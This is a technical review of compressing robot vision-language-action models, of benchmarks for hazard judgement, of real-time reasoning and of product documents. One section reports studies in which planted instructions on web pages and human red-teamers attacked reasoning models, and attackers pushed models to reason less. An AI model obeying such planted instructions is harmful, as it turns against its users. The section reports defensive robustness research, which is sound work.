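Pruning can shrink a model much more than quantization does. In *SPAR*, Zheng, Fang and colleagues (2026) pruned the language model inside π0.5 from 2.34 billion parameters to as few as 90 million, but did not prune the image encoder or action expert. They removed channels, the numbers that a layer computes and passes on. During training on LIBERO, the method identified which channels the robot could do without. They then removed those channels, continued training the model on demonstrations, and finally trained it by trial and error in simulation. The original model got the same kind of trial-and-error training.

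| Total parameters | Time per call on a Jetson AGX Orin | LIBERO | LIBERO-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.37 billion (original) | 295 ms | 97.70% | 84.45% |
| 1.78 billion | 166 ms | 97.80% | 78.20% |
| 1.61 billion | 163 ms | 97.55% | 73.14% |
| 1.44 billion | 156 ms | 96.50% | 66.29% |
| 1.29 billion | 152 ms | 95.45% | 62.71% |
| 1.12 billion | 149 ms | 93.45% | 56.81% |

The model with 1.78 billion parameters matched the original on standard tasks but scored more than six points lower under perturbation. The smallest model scored 4.25 points lower on standard tasks and 27.64 points lower under perturbation.

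The first round of pruning saved 129 ms and lowered robustness by about six points. Going from 1.78 to 1.12 billion parameters saved only another 17 ms and lowered robustness by 21 points. By then the language model accounted for little of each call's running time, so shrinking it further could not save much. A builder who kept pruning until standard LIBERO scores began to drop would lose a lot of robustness for little extra speed.

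The smallest model performed worst with reworded instructions, scoring 37.5% compared with the original's 84.3%, and with a changed starting pose, scoring 34.8% compared with 77.9%. Moving the camera lowered its score by less than three points. The universal law of robustness concerns tiny changes to the input, so it does not explain this pattern.

Trial-and-error practice raised the pruned models' LIBERO-Plus scores by 5.5 to 9.4 points, although they practised only on standard tasks. It raised the original model's score by 0.5 points. This practice can therefore repair some of the harm from pruning without training on the perturbations.

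Zheng and colleagues also tested a less severely pruned model on a physical two-armed robot. With 40% fewer parameters, it succeeded in 76 of 120 trials, compared with 85 of 120 for the original. That difference could be due to chance.

### Why familiar tasks hide the loss

Suppose a gripper can miss the middle of a handle by up to 10 mm and still pick up the cup. In a familiar scene, the original model might miss by 3 mm, and compression might add another 2 mm without causing a failure. In an unfamiliar scene, where the original model already misses by 9 mm, the same extra 2 mm would make the robot fail to pick up the cup. Bukhari and colleagues give the similar explanation that a small error can change a decision the model was already unsure about. This explanation fits their finding that losses grew as the perturbations became stronger.

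Pruning may also make a robot worse at following reworded instructions. The method used by Zheng and colleagues keeps the channels that help on LIBERO, where training uses fixed instructions, so it may remove channels that help only when an instruction is reworded. Simple quantization rounds every weight slightly and does not single out these channels, which may be why it did much less harm. Standard LIBERO would reveal little of the damage, since a robot can do many of the tasks without reading the instruction.

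Small tests also hide losses. With only 50 attempts per group of LIBERO tasks, the average has a margin of error of 4.7 points, according to Bukhari and colleagues. Most of the losses from 4-bit quantization would be too small to detect with that margin.

### Discarding most of the image

Some methods save a lot of time with almost no loss of robustness. A VLA such as π0.5 divides each camera image into 256 pieces, called visual tokens, and many of them show nothing relevant to the task. *When and What to Prune?* (Shi, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) presents SAPrune, which keeps only 32 of the 256 tokens and needs no retraining.

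SAPrune reduces the number of tokens in three stages, from 256 to 128, then 64, then 32. It chooses the stages from recordings of how the model's attention to the image shifts from layer to layer, so that it prunes only after the attention settles. At each stage it keeps the tokens that most influence the action, plus some that provide different information, such as details of nearby objects.

Shi and colleagues ran π0.5 with and without SAPrune on all 10,030 variants in LIBERO-Plus. The full model succeeded on 85.7% of them and the pruned model on 84.5%. Across the seven types of perturbation, the largest gap was 1.5 percentage points, for image noise. They had set up SAPrune using only standard LIBERO, so the pruning was not tuned to the perturbations. Pruning reduced the time between image and command from 91 to 60 ms on an RTX 5090 graphics card.

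SAPrune also did well on a physical arm controlled by π0. In 400 trials of grasping, placing and stacking cubes, the success rate was 54.0%, compared with 55.5% for the full model. It fell most in stacking, the longest task, from 30% to 25%.

The success rate depends heavily on how a method chooses which tokens to keep. With π0 on standard LIBERO, SAPrune succeeded 93.1% of the time, while four other pruning methods that also kept 32 tokens per image scored between 52.4% and 73.0%. On OpenVLA, SAPrune scored 74.0%, compared with 55.1% for discarding the tokens all at once in an early layer.

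*POKE* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar spread. The method trains a very small network to predict how much each token affects the robot's action. When it kept 64 of the 512 tokens from two cameras, the same proportion as SAPrune, π0.5's success on standard LIBERO fell only from 96.5% to 95.4%. With 32 tokens, success was 90.8% with POKE and 47.4% with FastV, an earlier method. The paper reports that POKE's advantage over other methods was even larger on LIBERO-Plus.

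Pruning tokens preserves what the model has learned and lets it process different parts of each new scene. However, LIBERO-Plus scores only task completion, so a method that discarded the part of the image showing a bystander's hand would lose no points for doing so.

### A smaller model that did better

In *MambaAct*, Pham, Le and colleagues (2026) replaced π0.5's action expert, the part that most quantization methods leave alone, with a smaller network. This cut the action expert from 311.5 million parameters to 29.7 million. The original is a Transformer, which compares every element of a sequence with every other. The replacement is a Mamba network, which works through the sequence in order and carries forward a running summary. The whole model shrank from 3.62 billion to 2.96 billion parameters.

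The time per call on an H100 fell from 229 to 108 ms, a large saving because the action expert runs ten times per chunk. Average success on standard LIBERO rose from 96.7% to 97.8% over three training runs. On LIBERO-Plus, it rose from 78.7% to 79.7%. The new model performed better with changed starting poses (77.6% compared with 70.9%) but worse with image noise (73.5% compared with 77.4%).

Pham and colleagues then had a physical arm pour nuts from one container into another and move a tube between holders. Both models succeeded every time with objects in familiar positions. With objects in positions that weren't in the training demonstrations, the smaller model scored 95.2% on pouring and 82.7% on the tube task, while π0.5 scored 86.5% and 76.9%. The smaller model was also faster, taking 83 ms per call compared with 125 ms for π0.5.

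These trials show that a smaller, faster model need not be less robust, but they do not establish that the smaller one is better. Each score comes from 52 trials, with half credit for partial success, so the differences equal about four and a half successful trials for pouring and three for the tube. The physical trials varied only the positions of objects, not the lighting or camera.

A further experiment separated the effect of size from that of design. A Transformer as small as the Mamba network, also trained from scratch, succeeded on 85.7% of standard LIBERO tasks, while the Mamba version from the same training seed reached 98.4%. The small Transformer was even faster, at 74 ms per call. A builder who only shrank the original design would probably have concluded that the action expert had to be large.

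The researchers also used only the first 12 of the language model's 18 layers, which cut the total to 2.30 billion parameters. In physical trials under unfamiliar conditions, this version scored 92.3% on pouring and 84.6% on the tube task. Both scores still exceed those of the original π0.5, although SPAR's results show how much other ways of shrinking the language model can reduce robustness.

### Distilling a driving model

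*RT-VLA* (Huang, Hua and colleagues, 2026) distilled a smaller model from SimLingo, a driving model that comments in words on the traffic around it. The smaller model learned from recorded driving and from SimLingo's planned path, comments and internal representations.

On 220 routes in the CARLA driving simulator, the small model had a driving score of 85.19, compared with 85.07 for SimLingo. The score combines progress along the route with penalties for collisions and other violations. The time per frame fell from 1,544 to 34 ms on the same datacentre chip. When the small model was trained without SimLingo as a teacher, it scored 34.05, so its training affected the score far more than its size did.

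Most of the speedup, however, came from leaving out language, which saved about 1.5 s. A version of SimLingo without language took 41 ms and scored 85.94. Shrinking the model through distillation then saved another 7 ms. The small model took 34 ms when driving without comments and 196 ms with comments switched on.

The results also provide little evidence about unfamiliar conditions, because Huang and colleagues trained the model on data from the same simulator they used to test it. They acknowledge that rare situations, real roads and mistakes inherited from the teacher could make the model less reliable. The driving score also does not seem to penalise delay much, since SimLingo did as well at 1.5 s per frame as its successor did at 34 ms. In some of the researchers' examples, the small model still ran a red light and hit another car.

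### How to isolate the effect of size

Only comparisons within a study are informative, because scores for the same unmodified model range more widely across studies than most of the losses from compression. The unmodified π0.5 scored 78.7% on LIBERO-Plus in tests by Pham and colleagues, 84.0% in those by Zheng and colleagues before trial-and-error practice, and 94.6% in those by Ruan and colleagues. The three groups trained it differently and used different software or selections of tasks.

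A cleaner experiment would train several sizes of one design from scratch on the same data, with several runs per size, and test them with the same software on identical perturbed tasks. SPAR comes closest to this with five pruned models that went through the same steps, so the fall from 78.20% to 56.81% between the largest and smallest is good evidence that heavier pruning reduces robustness. The result does not show how robust a model designed to be small would be, because such a model would never have had to relearn its tasks after losing most of its channels.

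The experiment would also need moving objects. LIBERO's objects stay still, so a model's speed doesn't improve its score. SPAR's first round of pruning lowered the score under perturbation by six points but made each call 129 ms faster. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, an extra 100 ms of delay lowered the full-size π0.5's score by 31 points at setting a bowl on a moving plate. A robot that works among moving objects might therefore gain more from the faster model than it loses, but none of these studies tested a compressed model with moving objects and unfamiliar conditions at the same time.

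## Tests of hazard judgement with small models and short reasoning

Because LIBERO-Plus scores only task completion, researchers test hazard recognition separately, usually by showing a model a scene and asking what could go wrong. Most of these tests don't count response time, so a model that answers after 30 seconds can score as well as one that answers at once. In other tests, the situation keeps changing while the model reasons, but the setting is a game, a simulated street or a stream of messages. Both kinds of test measure judgement but not how a physical robot moves.

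### Questions about injuries

ASIMOV-2.0, a benchmark from Google DeepMind, does not time responses. Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues built it from injury reports from US emergency departments and described it in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025). A language model turned the reports into scenarios, and human raters supplied the reference answers.

The text part has 319 scenarios. In one, a three-year-old has a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth. The model picks the most likely injury from four options and rates its severity. It then judges a proposed action, such as alerting the grandmother, and rates how severe the likely injury would be afterwards.

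The largest models tested were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, all current in September 2025. On average they picked the right injury 92.3% of the time and judged correctly whether a risk was highly severe 88.7% of the time. Smaller versions generally did worse, but not in order of size. GPT-5 mini scored 20% lower than GPT-5 on the type of injury, while the even smaller GPT-5 nano scored only 5% lower. On severity, mini scored 19% lower and nano 17% lower. The drops from Claude Opus 4.1 to Claude Sonnet 4 and from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 2.5 Flash were smaller. The gap between mini and nano on the type of injury is too large to be chance with 319 scenarios, so something other than size, perhaps training, must also matter.

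All the models scored lower on judging actions than on judging scenes. The best scored 74% on the effect of the proposed action and 66% on the severity of the remaining risk. Most of the smaller models, though not Gemini 2.5 Flash, did much worse. These scores are more relevant to a robot than the 92.3%, because a robot has to choose what to do about a risk as well as identify it.

The video part has 287 computer-generated clips of five to ten seconds, 94 of which show a realistic injury. GPT-5 was 40% less accurate at recognising risks in video than in text, and Claude Opus 4.1 was 27% less accurate. The models also had to name the last moment at which a humanoid robot could have prevented the injury. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was within 0.75 s of the human answer on average, and within 0.5 s in 56% of the clips.

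An error of 0.75 s could decide whether a robot arrives in time, since a person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 1.2 m in that time. Part of the error may come from the human answers, because Jindal and colleagues accepted clips on which the raters' times had a standard deviation of up to a second. But the test is easier than a real intervention, because the model answers questions about a finished recording and the time it takes to answer does not count.

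The third part has 164 images, each with a rule about what the robot can safely handle. One rule is that each arm can lift 10 kg, objects between 10 and 20 kg need both arms, and the robot cannot lift more than 20 kg. The model has to point to the objects that satisfy the rule, and a single point on a forbidden object counts as a violation. The models broke the rules in 38.6% to 75% of cases. They did worst on rules about the gripper. When the gripper was a simple clamp that could not hold an object with off-centre weight, the three largest models all chose an unsafe place to grasp.

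A model that never pointed at anything would score perfectly on this measure, so a low violation rate could also come from too much caution.

### Longer reasoning and better reasoning

Jindal and colleagues then varied how much the models reasoned before pointing. More reasoning reduced violations in all the model families and helped small models most, which narrowed their gap with the large ones. The GPT models did not improve steadily from medium to high effort, though. A builder could therefore offset some of a small model's weakness by letting it reason longer, but this uses up part of the time the small model was meant to save.

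In a further experiment, Jindal and colleagues trained a robotics version of Gemini on 200 images with rules. The model was trained to reason in a fixed pattern: list every object in the image, mark each one as allowed or forbidden, and point only to the allowed ones. They then trained it by trial and error, penalising violations. The resulting model broke the rules less often than any of the others, and its reasoning was half as long as before.

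In one example of the earlier failure, the image contains a climbing rope that glows from friction, and the robot must not touch anything hot. The original model wrote four paragraphs of analysis and correctly identified the hot part of the rope, but then pointed to it because it had treated the request as a search for forbidden objects. More reasoning of the same sort would not necessarily have corrected this mistake.

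The 200 training images came from the same procedure as the test images, so the trained model may do less well with rules and scenes of a different type. Its general skill at pointing to objects fell by one to three percentage points on each measure, which could be due to chance.

### Scores from 2026

*GuardianBench* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including several from late 2025, but again did not time them. It has 1,512 household scenes, each with one safe and one hazardous instruction. For example, a living room contains a scented candle, a lighter and a curtained window. Lighting the candle on the coffee table is safe, but lighting it and putting it on the windowsill could start a fire. Neither the scene nor the instruction looks dangerous alone, so the model has to consider them together.

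| Model | Hazardous instructions flagged | Safe instructions approved | Both correct for the same scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 31.9% | 94.4% | 28.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.6% | 96.8% | 18.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.6% | 94.0% | 16.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 39.3% | 92.5% | 35.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.9% | 87.7% | 43.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B Instruct | 32.6% | 92.1% | 29.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B Thinking | 47.8% | 83.7% | 38.6% |

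On average, the 13 models in the main comparison judged both instructions correctly 24.1% of the time. Random guessing would give 25%, but the models were not guessing. When Claude Opus 4.5 gave the two instructions different verdicts, it got both right more than 90% of the time, and its usual mistake was to approve both.

These scores differ greatly from the 92.3% on ASIMOV-2.0, probably in large part because the questions take a different form. In ASIMOV-2.0, the model must choose which of four injuries is most likely, so the question itself reveals that there is a hazard, whereas a robot tidying a living room gets no such hint.

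Size again has an uneven effect. Larger Claude models did better than smaller ones, but Gemini 3 Flash did better than the larger Gemini 3 Pro. Lu and colleagues leave the Gemini models out of their main comparison because related models helped to create the benchmark. Llama 4 Maverick, with 400 billion parameters, got both instructions right for only 14.7% of scenes, compared with 20.9% for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model.

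The version of Qwen3-VL that reasons at length flagged 15 percentage points more hazards than the ordinary version, but it also rejected more safe instructions. All the models had to write a short explanation before giving a verdict, so the comparison is between short and long reasoning. The two versions were also trained separately, which may explain some of the difference.

### When short reasoning begins to win

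*Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Real-Time Reasoning Gym, a set of three games that continue while the player decides what to do. In Freeway the player crosses lanes of traffic, in Snake it collects food that soon disappears, and in Overcooked it cooks with a partner. The game advances each time the model generates a fixed number of tokens. If the model has not chosen an action by then, the game uses a default, such as continuing in the same direction.

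The researchers compared DeepSeek-V3, which answers fairly quickly, with DeepSeek-R1, which reasons for as long as it needs and then carries out a plan of several moves. The table gives their scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, at medium difficulty. The approximate times are based on the speed of about 0.047 s per token that Wen, Ye and colleagues measured on DeepSeek's own service.

| Tokens per game step | Approximate time | Freeway: V3 / R1 | Snake: V3 / R1 | Overcooked: V3 / R1 |
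|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 25 minutes | 0.29 / 0.96 | 0.48 / 0.96 | 0.38 / 0.84 |
| 16,000 | 13 minutes | 0.29 / 0.90 | 0.48 / 0.40 | 0.38 / 1.00 |
| 8,000 | 6 minutes | 0.29 / 0.23 | 0.48 / 0.03 | 0.38 / 0.09 |
| 4,000 | 3 minutes | 0.29 / 0.12 | 0.48 / 0.02 | 0.38 / 0.02 |

The quick model starts to do better between 16,000 and 8,000 tokens per step in Freeway and Overcooked, and between 32,000 and 16,000 in Snake. A later model, DeepSeek-V3.2, allows a cleaner comparison because it can run with reasoning switched on or off. On the hard versions of the games, its crossover points also lie between 32,000 and 8,000 tokens.

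These times are very long for a robot. Faster hardware would shorten them, but 8,000 tokens would still take eight seconds at 1,000 tokens a second. Reasoning this long is therefore suited to planning a route or a day's work, but is of little use for reacting to a falling cup.

Forcing R1 to stop reasoning at 4,000 tokens did not solve the problem. In tests by Wen, Ye and colleagues, it scored 0.02 in Snake and zero in the other two games, far below V3. Like other "contract" algorithms, it usually had no valid action ready when it had to stop. Builders who need quick answers may do better with a model trained to answer quickly than with a reasoning model that is cut off.

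The researchers also combined the two models by giving R1's unfinished reasoning to V3 before each move. At 8,000 tokens per step, the combination scored 0.85 in Freeway, 0.54 in Snake and 0.92 in Overcooked, better than either model alone. At 4,000 tokens, it scored slightly lower than V3 alone in Snake.

### Learning to reason against the clock

The crossover depends on training as well as time. R1 learned to reason on problems that stay the same until it answers. In *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 4 billion parameters on versions of Frogger and Snake that kept running while it reasoned. The games advanced every 50 to 400 tokens, at least ten times as often as the fastest setting in the Gym.

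In training, the model practised in the moving game, received each new state of the game in the middle of its reasoning, and played at a speed that started slow and increased as training went on. The table shows how often differently trained versions of the same model won a Frogger task they had not trained on.

| Tokens per game step | Trained without a clock | Trained with a fixed limit on reasoning | Trained with all three elements |
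|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 49.2% | 97.2% | 94.6% |
| 200 | 8.0% | 27.8% | 91.8% |
| 100 | 0.3% | 27.3% | 88.3% |
| 50 | 0.0% | 24.2% | 69.3% |

The models also failed for different reasons. The model trained without a clock lost only when cars hit it while it was still reasoning. The model with a fixed limit always moved in time, but it often moved into a car. The third model made both mistakes, but less often. At 50 tokens per step, it reacted too late in 19.0% of games and made a wrong move in 11.7%.

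A version that answered without reasoning did not beat the fully trained model at any speed. In these games, then, skipping reasoning altogether was not the best policy at any level of time pressure. The best policy was to reason briefly and to judge when a situation needed more reasoning.

VLA-0, a model of similar size, took about 30 ms per token on a Jetson, so 50 tokens would take 1.5 s on a robot's own computer. That might be fast enough for a delivery robot choosing when to cross a path, but it is too slow for grasping a moving object. Schneider and colleagues acknowledge that slowing the world down during training is possible only in simulation, and they tested only two simple games with a few possible moves.

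In Snake, at 50 tokens per step, speeding up gradually during training raised the model's share of the possible reward on familiar tasks from 0.60 to 0.85. A model that trains only at full speed may never discover good strategies that it could first learn slowly and then carry out faster.

### Decisions that go out of date

Lin and Wang (2026) tested a setting closer to ordinary work in *StreamDecisionBench*. One of the scenarios is an assembly station, where a model reads part scans and torque measurements and tells a worker whether to continue, wait or repair something. Each instruction stays on display until the next one appears, so a late answer leaves the worker with an outdated instruction. The main score is the share of time that the displayed decision is correct.

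Suppose a model is always right but answers $L$ seconds late. If the correct decision takes $K$ successive values over a period of $H$ seconds, and each lasts longer than $L$, the model's score is

$$A = 1 - \frac{KL}{H}$$

If new information arrives every two seconds, each scenario lasts 120 s and requires about 23 successive decisions on average. A model that made no mistakes but took 1.5 s to decide would be right 71% of the time, compared with 96% if it took 0.23 s.

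Lin and Wang recorded each model's answers and delays, and calculated scores for update intervals from 0.5 to 8 s. Jev is a commercial model designed for quick decisions.

| Model | Reasoning | Correct if time is ignored | Share of time correct, all scenarios | Share of time correct, assembly station |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Low | 99.9% | 49.5% | 49.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Low | 95.8% | 52.1% | 49.3% |
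| GPT-5.6 Terra | None | 81.9% | 55.5% | 50.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Low | 89.9% | 45.5% | 44.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | None | 43.5% | 30.9% | 19.6% |
| Jev | Not varied | 62.4% | 58.5% | 61.2% |

Astra almost never made a mistake, yet its decisions were out of date about half the time. Its median response took 2.35 s, compared with 0.23 s for Jev. Switching off reasoning made Terra 0.77 s faster and may have slightly improved its judgement, although the gain is within the variation between runs. The same change made Luna 1.13 s faster but made its judgement much worse.

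The ranking depends on how fast the situation changes. Jev's overall lead comes from the tests with the shortest intervals between updates. When information arrived every eight seconds, Astra was best, with a correct decision in force 87.5% of the time. A builder needs to know how often the right decision changes where the system will work before choosing between a quick model and an accurate one.

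The information in these scenarios follows a fixed script, so a wrong instruction cannot cause a faulty part or an injury later. The simulated streets in *RT-Safe* do respond to the agent's actions, and longer reasoning increased collisions there overall.

### Model size under time pressure

In *Win Fast or Lose Slow*, Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on the fighting game Street Fighter and simulated share trading, both of which reward speed. They also sped up the models by storing some layers at 4-bit precision and the rest at 8-bit.

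In Street Fighter, a 3-billion-parameter model that responded in 195 ms played best. It beat both a 7-billion-parameter model that took 354 ms and a 1.5-billion-parameter model that took 142 ms. The game accepts about one action every 200 ms, so the smallest model's extra speed didn't help, and its decisions were worse.

In trading, the largest model did best. It had 14 billion parameters, responded in 713 ms and earned 26.5% in a day. The listed 7-billion-parameter models were faster, but the extra speed mainly got them better prices on bad trades. They all lost money, and the slowest of them lost the least.

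In Street Fighter, compressing the 3-billion-parameter model helped only up to a point. With all its layers in 8 bits, the model won 72.5% of its matches against the 16-bit original. It won 80.0% with 30% of its layers in 4 bits, but only 12.5% with 60% of them in 4 bits. The rise from 72.5% to 80.0% is three matches out of 40 and could be chance, but the drop to 12.5% is clear.

Kang and colleagues simulated a single day of trading in only two companies' shares, using a formula they chose to give faster traders better prices. The exact best speed they found is therefore of little use outside these tests. More generally, a faster model helps only if the task can use the extra speed and the model still makes good enough decisions, as Lin and Wang also found.

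### Reasoning as a defence against attack

Shorter reasoning may also make a machine easier to mislead on purpose. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025) with the reasoning models o1-preview and o1-mini. They let the models reason for longer without training them against the attacks or warning them. When the task had one clear right answer, such as solving a sum or answering a question from a web page that contained planted instructions, attacks usually succeeded less often as the models reasoned for longer, and in many cases the success rate fell towards zero.

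They also tested a version of o1 on images that commonly confuse image classifiers and on images that researchers had altered to mislead another company's model. Longer reasoning generally improved its accuracy on both. This is their most relevant experiment for a robot looking at a tampered road sign. However, nobody had adapted the altered images to o1, and an attacker who did might succeed more often.

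In another test, forty people tried to make o1-preview break its content rules. They needed 11.0 attempts on average at the lowest level of reasoning and 22.6 at the highest, but the three levels in between hardly differed (16.8, 15.6 and 15.9).

Extra reasoning did little to stop attacks when the rules were ambiguous, because attackers could find requests that the rules did not clearly forbid. Longer reasoning might therefore help a robot resist attacks on a clear rule, such as a ban on lifting more than 20 kg, much more than attacks on a vague one, such as "do nothing dangerous".

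Zaremba and colleagues also found that attackers can sometimes get a model to reason less, which makes it easier to mislead. A tight deadline also makes a robot's model reason less, even with no attacker involved. Their tests had no deadlines, so they did not measure whether the extra protection from longer reasoning would be worth the delay.

*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) repeated parts of this work with 12 open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, sizes closer to what a robot could carry. One model, QwQ-32B, ignored about 35% of planted instructions when its reasoning was limited to 100 tokens and about 75% when the limit was 16,000. The prompts told the models to ignore such instructions, which probably helped. As in the OpenAI study, longer reasoning did not make the models noticeably better at refusing harmful requests.

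Longer reasoning became a weakness when attackers could see or exploit the reasoning itself. Each extra token is another chance for something harmful to appear, such as a secret or a step that follows the attacker's instruction. If every token carries a risk of at least $p$, the chance of at least one harmful token among $L$ is at least

$$1-(1-p)^L$$

If each token carries a risk of one in 10,000, the cumulative risk is 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. In the experiments, one model's reasoning stayed free of the attacker's instructions in about 90% of cases at the lower end of that range, but in fewer than 20% at the upper end. Most of these attacks did not necessarily succeed, because the final answer could still be safe. But the researchers also showed that a model that uses tools while it reasons can do harm before it gives a final answer. A robot that starts moving before it finishes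 reasoning could have the same problem.

Long reasoning can also reduce accuracy without an attacker. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) describes tasks designed to show this effect. On standard arithmetic tests, however, models stayed accurate however long they reasoned. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025), the benefit of further reasoning levelled off on questions that depend mainly on knowledge. Recognising a hazard often depends on knowledge too. If a model has never learned that two cleaning products give off a toxic gas when mixed, it is unlikely to work this out by reasoning for another ten seconds.

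*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) offers a partial explanation for the mixed results on attacks. Extra reasoning helped most in models that were already fairly robust, and model size did not explain this. Even brief training on examples of attacks made a model's later reasoning more effective against them. A small onboard model with such training might therefore gain more from a second of reasoning than a larger model without it.

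## What product documents and accident reports show

Model cards, company announcements and technical reports are the main public evidence on whether companies choose weaker models because of latency, since companies use them to explain their designs and sometimes to admit limits. Accident investigations are the main evidence on whether anyone has been hurt as a result. Laboratory experiments cannot answer either question. Company documents and accident investigations usually don't cover what a larger model would have done in the same robot or car, because that requires running both models on the same situation.

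### Google DeepMind's robot models

Google DeepMind used a smaller model in Gemini Robotics, the flagship VLA it announced in March 2025, because its bigger reasoning model was too slow for real-time control. According to the technical report, the VLA has a large part that runs in a datacentre and a small action decoder that runs on the robot. The large part is a distilled version of the reasoning model. Google DeepMind reduced the large part's response time from seconds to less than 160 ms, and the whole system took about 250 ms from image to action.

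Three months later the company released a smaller model that runs entirely on the robot. Parada (2025), in *Gemini Robotics On-Device brings AI to local robotic devices*, explains that some applications are sensitive to latency and some robots work where the network connection is poor or absent. Google DeepMind tested the new model, its flagship and the best earlier onboard model on nine tasks with changes in the scene, the instruction or the movement required. Depending on the type of change, the flagship succeeded in roughly 60 to 75% of attempts, the new onboard model in 52 to 74%, and the earlier onboard model in 11 to 36%.

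The newer onboard model did slightly worse than the flagship, but it beat the earlier onboard model by a much wider margin. A model can therefore run on the robot without most of the shortfall seen in earlier onboard models.

The onboard model fell further behind the flagship on newly learned tasks. After training on fewer than 100 examples of each of seven tasks, such as zipping a lunch box or pouring salad dressing, the flagship succeeded about 80% of the time and the onboard model about 68%. Parada recommends the flagship to developers who want the best results on unfamiliar tasks and complicated instructions.

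Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device Model Card* (2025), from the same day, describes the two models as performing "similarly" at generalising and following instructions. That description is generous, since the flagship is always ahead in the charts.

Google DeepMind's card for the second version, *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026), again describes the onboard model as competitive with larger models on tasks like those in its training, but now adds that it has a limited ability to generalise to other tasks. The card also lists difficulty with robots that have many joints. The limited generalisation resembles the result of the pruning experiments, in which smaller versions of π0.5 kept their scores on familiar tasks but lost them under perturbation. However, the 2026 card has no figures for a larger model, so the size of the gap is unknown.

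The second version learned much faster than the first on two types of robot that were not in its initial training, so the new admission does not mean that the model got worse. With the most training data per task, it succeeded 53.3% of the time on a small arm called the SO101, compared with 6.7% for the first version. On a robot made by Dexmate, the figures were 75.6% and 33.3%.

Google DeepMind writes on its product page for *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* that many robots have to work "without network latency or internet connectivity". Latency and missing connectivity are different problems. A robot in a basement with no signal needs an onboard model even if it has a minute to make each decision. A robot with a strict deadline may not need one if it is beside a fast server. An onboard product is therefore weak evidence that deadlines in particular are making models smaller.

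Google DeepMind tracked collisions, quality of motion and robustness in unfamiliar conditions during safety testing, but the model card includes none of the results. The company recommends that builders add separate controllers to prevent collisions and a reasoning model to recognise hazards. One model that could fill the second role is Gemini Robotics ER 2, which is based on Gemini 3.5 Flash (Google DeepMind, 2026). If a builder runs the reasoning model in a datacentre, the robot loses this hazard recognition whenever the connection fails, which is when the onboard model is most useful.

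### Which limit keeps the model small

In *Where Does a Robot Think*, the chip analysts Chiam, Fong and Shan (2026) argue that robot makers start with the computer a robot can carry and design a model to fit it. Language model developers, by contrast, train the best model they can and then find hardware to run it. The analysts put most leading robot models at 5 to 14 billion parameters, while the largest language models have trillions. The two main reasons they give are response time and the expense of putting a computer into every robot.

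DreamZero, a 14-billion-parameter model from NVIDIA, generates a video of what is about to happen and derives the robot's actions from it. It needed two datacentre processors to run about seven times a second. According to Chiam and colleagues, these together have around 20 times the computing power of a Jetson Thor, so the Jetson would manage roughly one run every three seconds. The model would still fit in the Jetson's 128 GB of memory, since its weights take up 28 GB at 16 bits per parameter. A model with a trillion parameters would not fit even at 4 bits each, however long the robot could wait for a response.

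Datacentre chips draw too much power to be mounted on the robot. One such chip draws 1.2 to 1.4 kW and needs liquid cooling, whereas the Jetson draws 40 to 130 W. A humanoid's battery stores about 2 kWh. By Chiam and colleagues' own figures, the datacentre chip would drain that battery in about an hour and a half if nothing else used it, not in minutes as they write. That is still impractical for a robot that also has to walk.

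Cost, by contrast, favours larger, shared computers. Chiam and colleagues tested how many robots could take turns on one datacentre chip running DreamZero, with each run providing 1.6 seconds of movement. With seven robots, 99% of responses arrived within 1.16 seconds, so no robot ran out of actions. But a moving plate would travel almost 12 cm in that time, so an action based on an image more than a second old would be of little use for setting a bowl on it. They also had the model refine each output only once, without the retraining that this normally requires, and did not check how well robots would perform their tasks.

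The network added little to the delay on the mobile robot that Physical Intelligence timed, but average delay is a poor measure of the risk. The danger is the occasional long gap, for example when a robot moves from one Wi-Fi access point to another. In slides about its fleet software, Agility, which makes warehouse humanoids, labels the network a "failure domain", meaning a part of the system that engineers should expect to fail. Its robots need commands that do no harm if they arrive twice. A builder who runs a model off the robot also needs a fallback for lost connections, and Chiam and colleagues recommend an age limit on actions that arrive over the network.

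These limits often occur together, so a company's reasons are hard to separate. In Microsoft's offloading study, for example, a faster model would have helped with onboard capacity and battery life only if it also used less memory or power.

Some models are small even when they don't run on an onboard computer. Physical Intelligence runs π0.7 off the robot, on an NVIDIA H100 that could hold a much larger model, yet π0.7 has only 5 billion parameters. Latency may be part of the reason, but so may the shortage of robot data, which Chiam and colleagues mention as a reason to doubt that making robot models larger will help as it did for language models.

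### A robot that folds laundry

Sunday, a US start-up, makes a household robot called Memo. *狂叠近2000件衣服！华人博士造的机器人，这回真进家门干活了* (周, 2026) reports that Sunday designs the robot's sensors, computer and model together, and speeds up its software with compilation, merged operations and quantization so that the same computing budget can support a larger model. In this account, quantization allows more parameters as well as a shorter delay, which differs from the response to limited computing that the usual argument assumes. The report is second-hand and does not give the model's size.

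Chiam and colleagues suggest that a company like Sunday might start with a model small enough to run on a Jetson or a consumer graphics card partly because its first robots have a narrow job. A robot that only folds laundry may not need the general knowledge of a large model.

The early results are good. In autumn 2026, Memo folded 1,860 items over 121 sessions in 20 homes that were new to it. It worked without a human operator taking control for 99.8% of the time, and interventions lasted just under three minutes on average. At the speed Sunday measured in July, folding that many items would take about 72 hours, so operators would have been in control for roughly nine minutes, or three interventions. 周 also reports no hardware failures in any of the robots.

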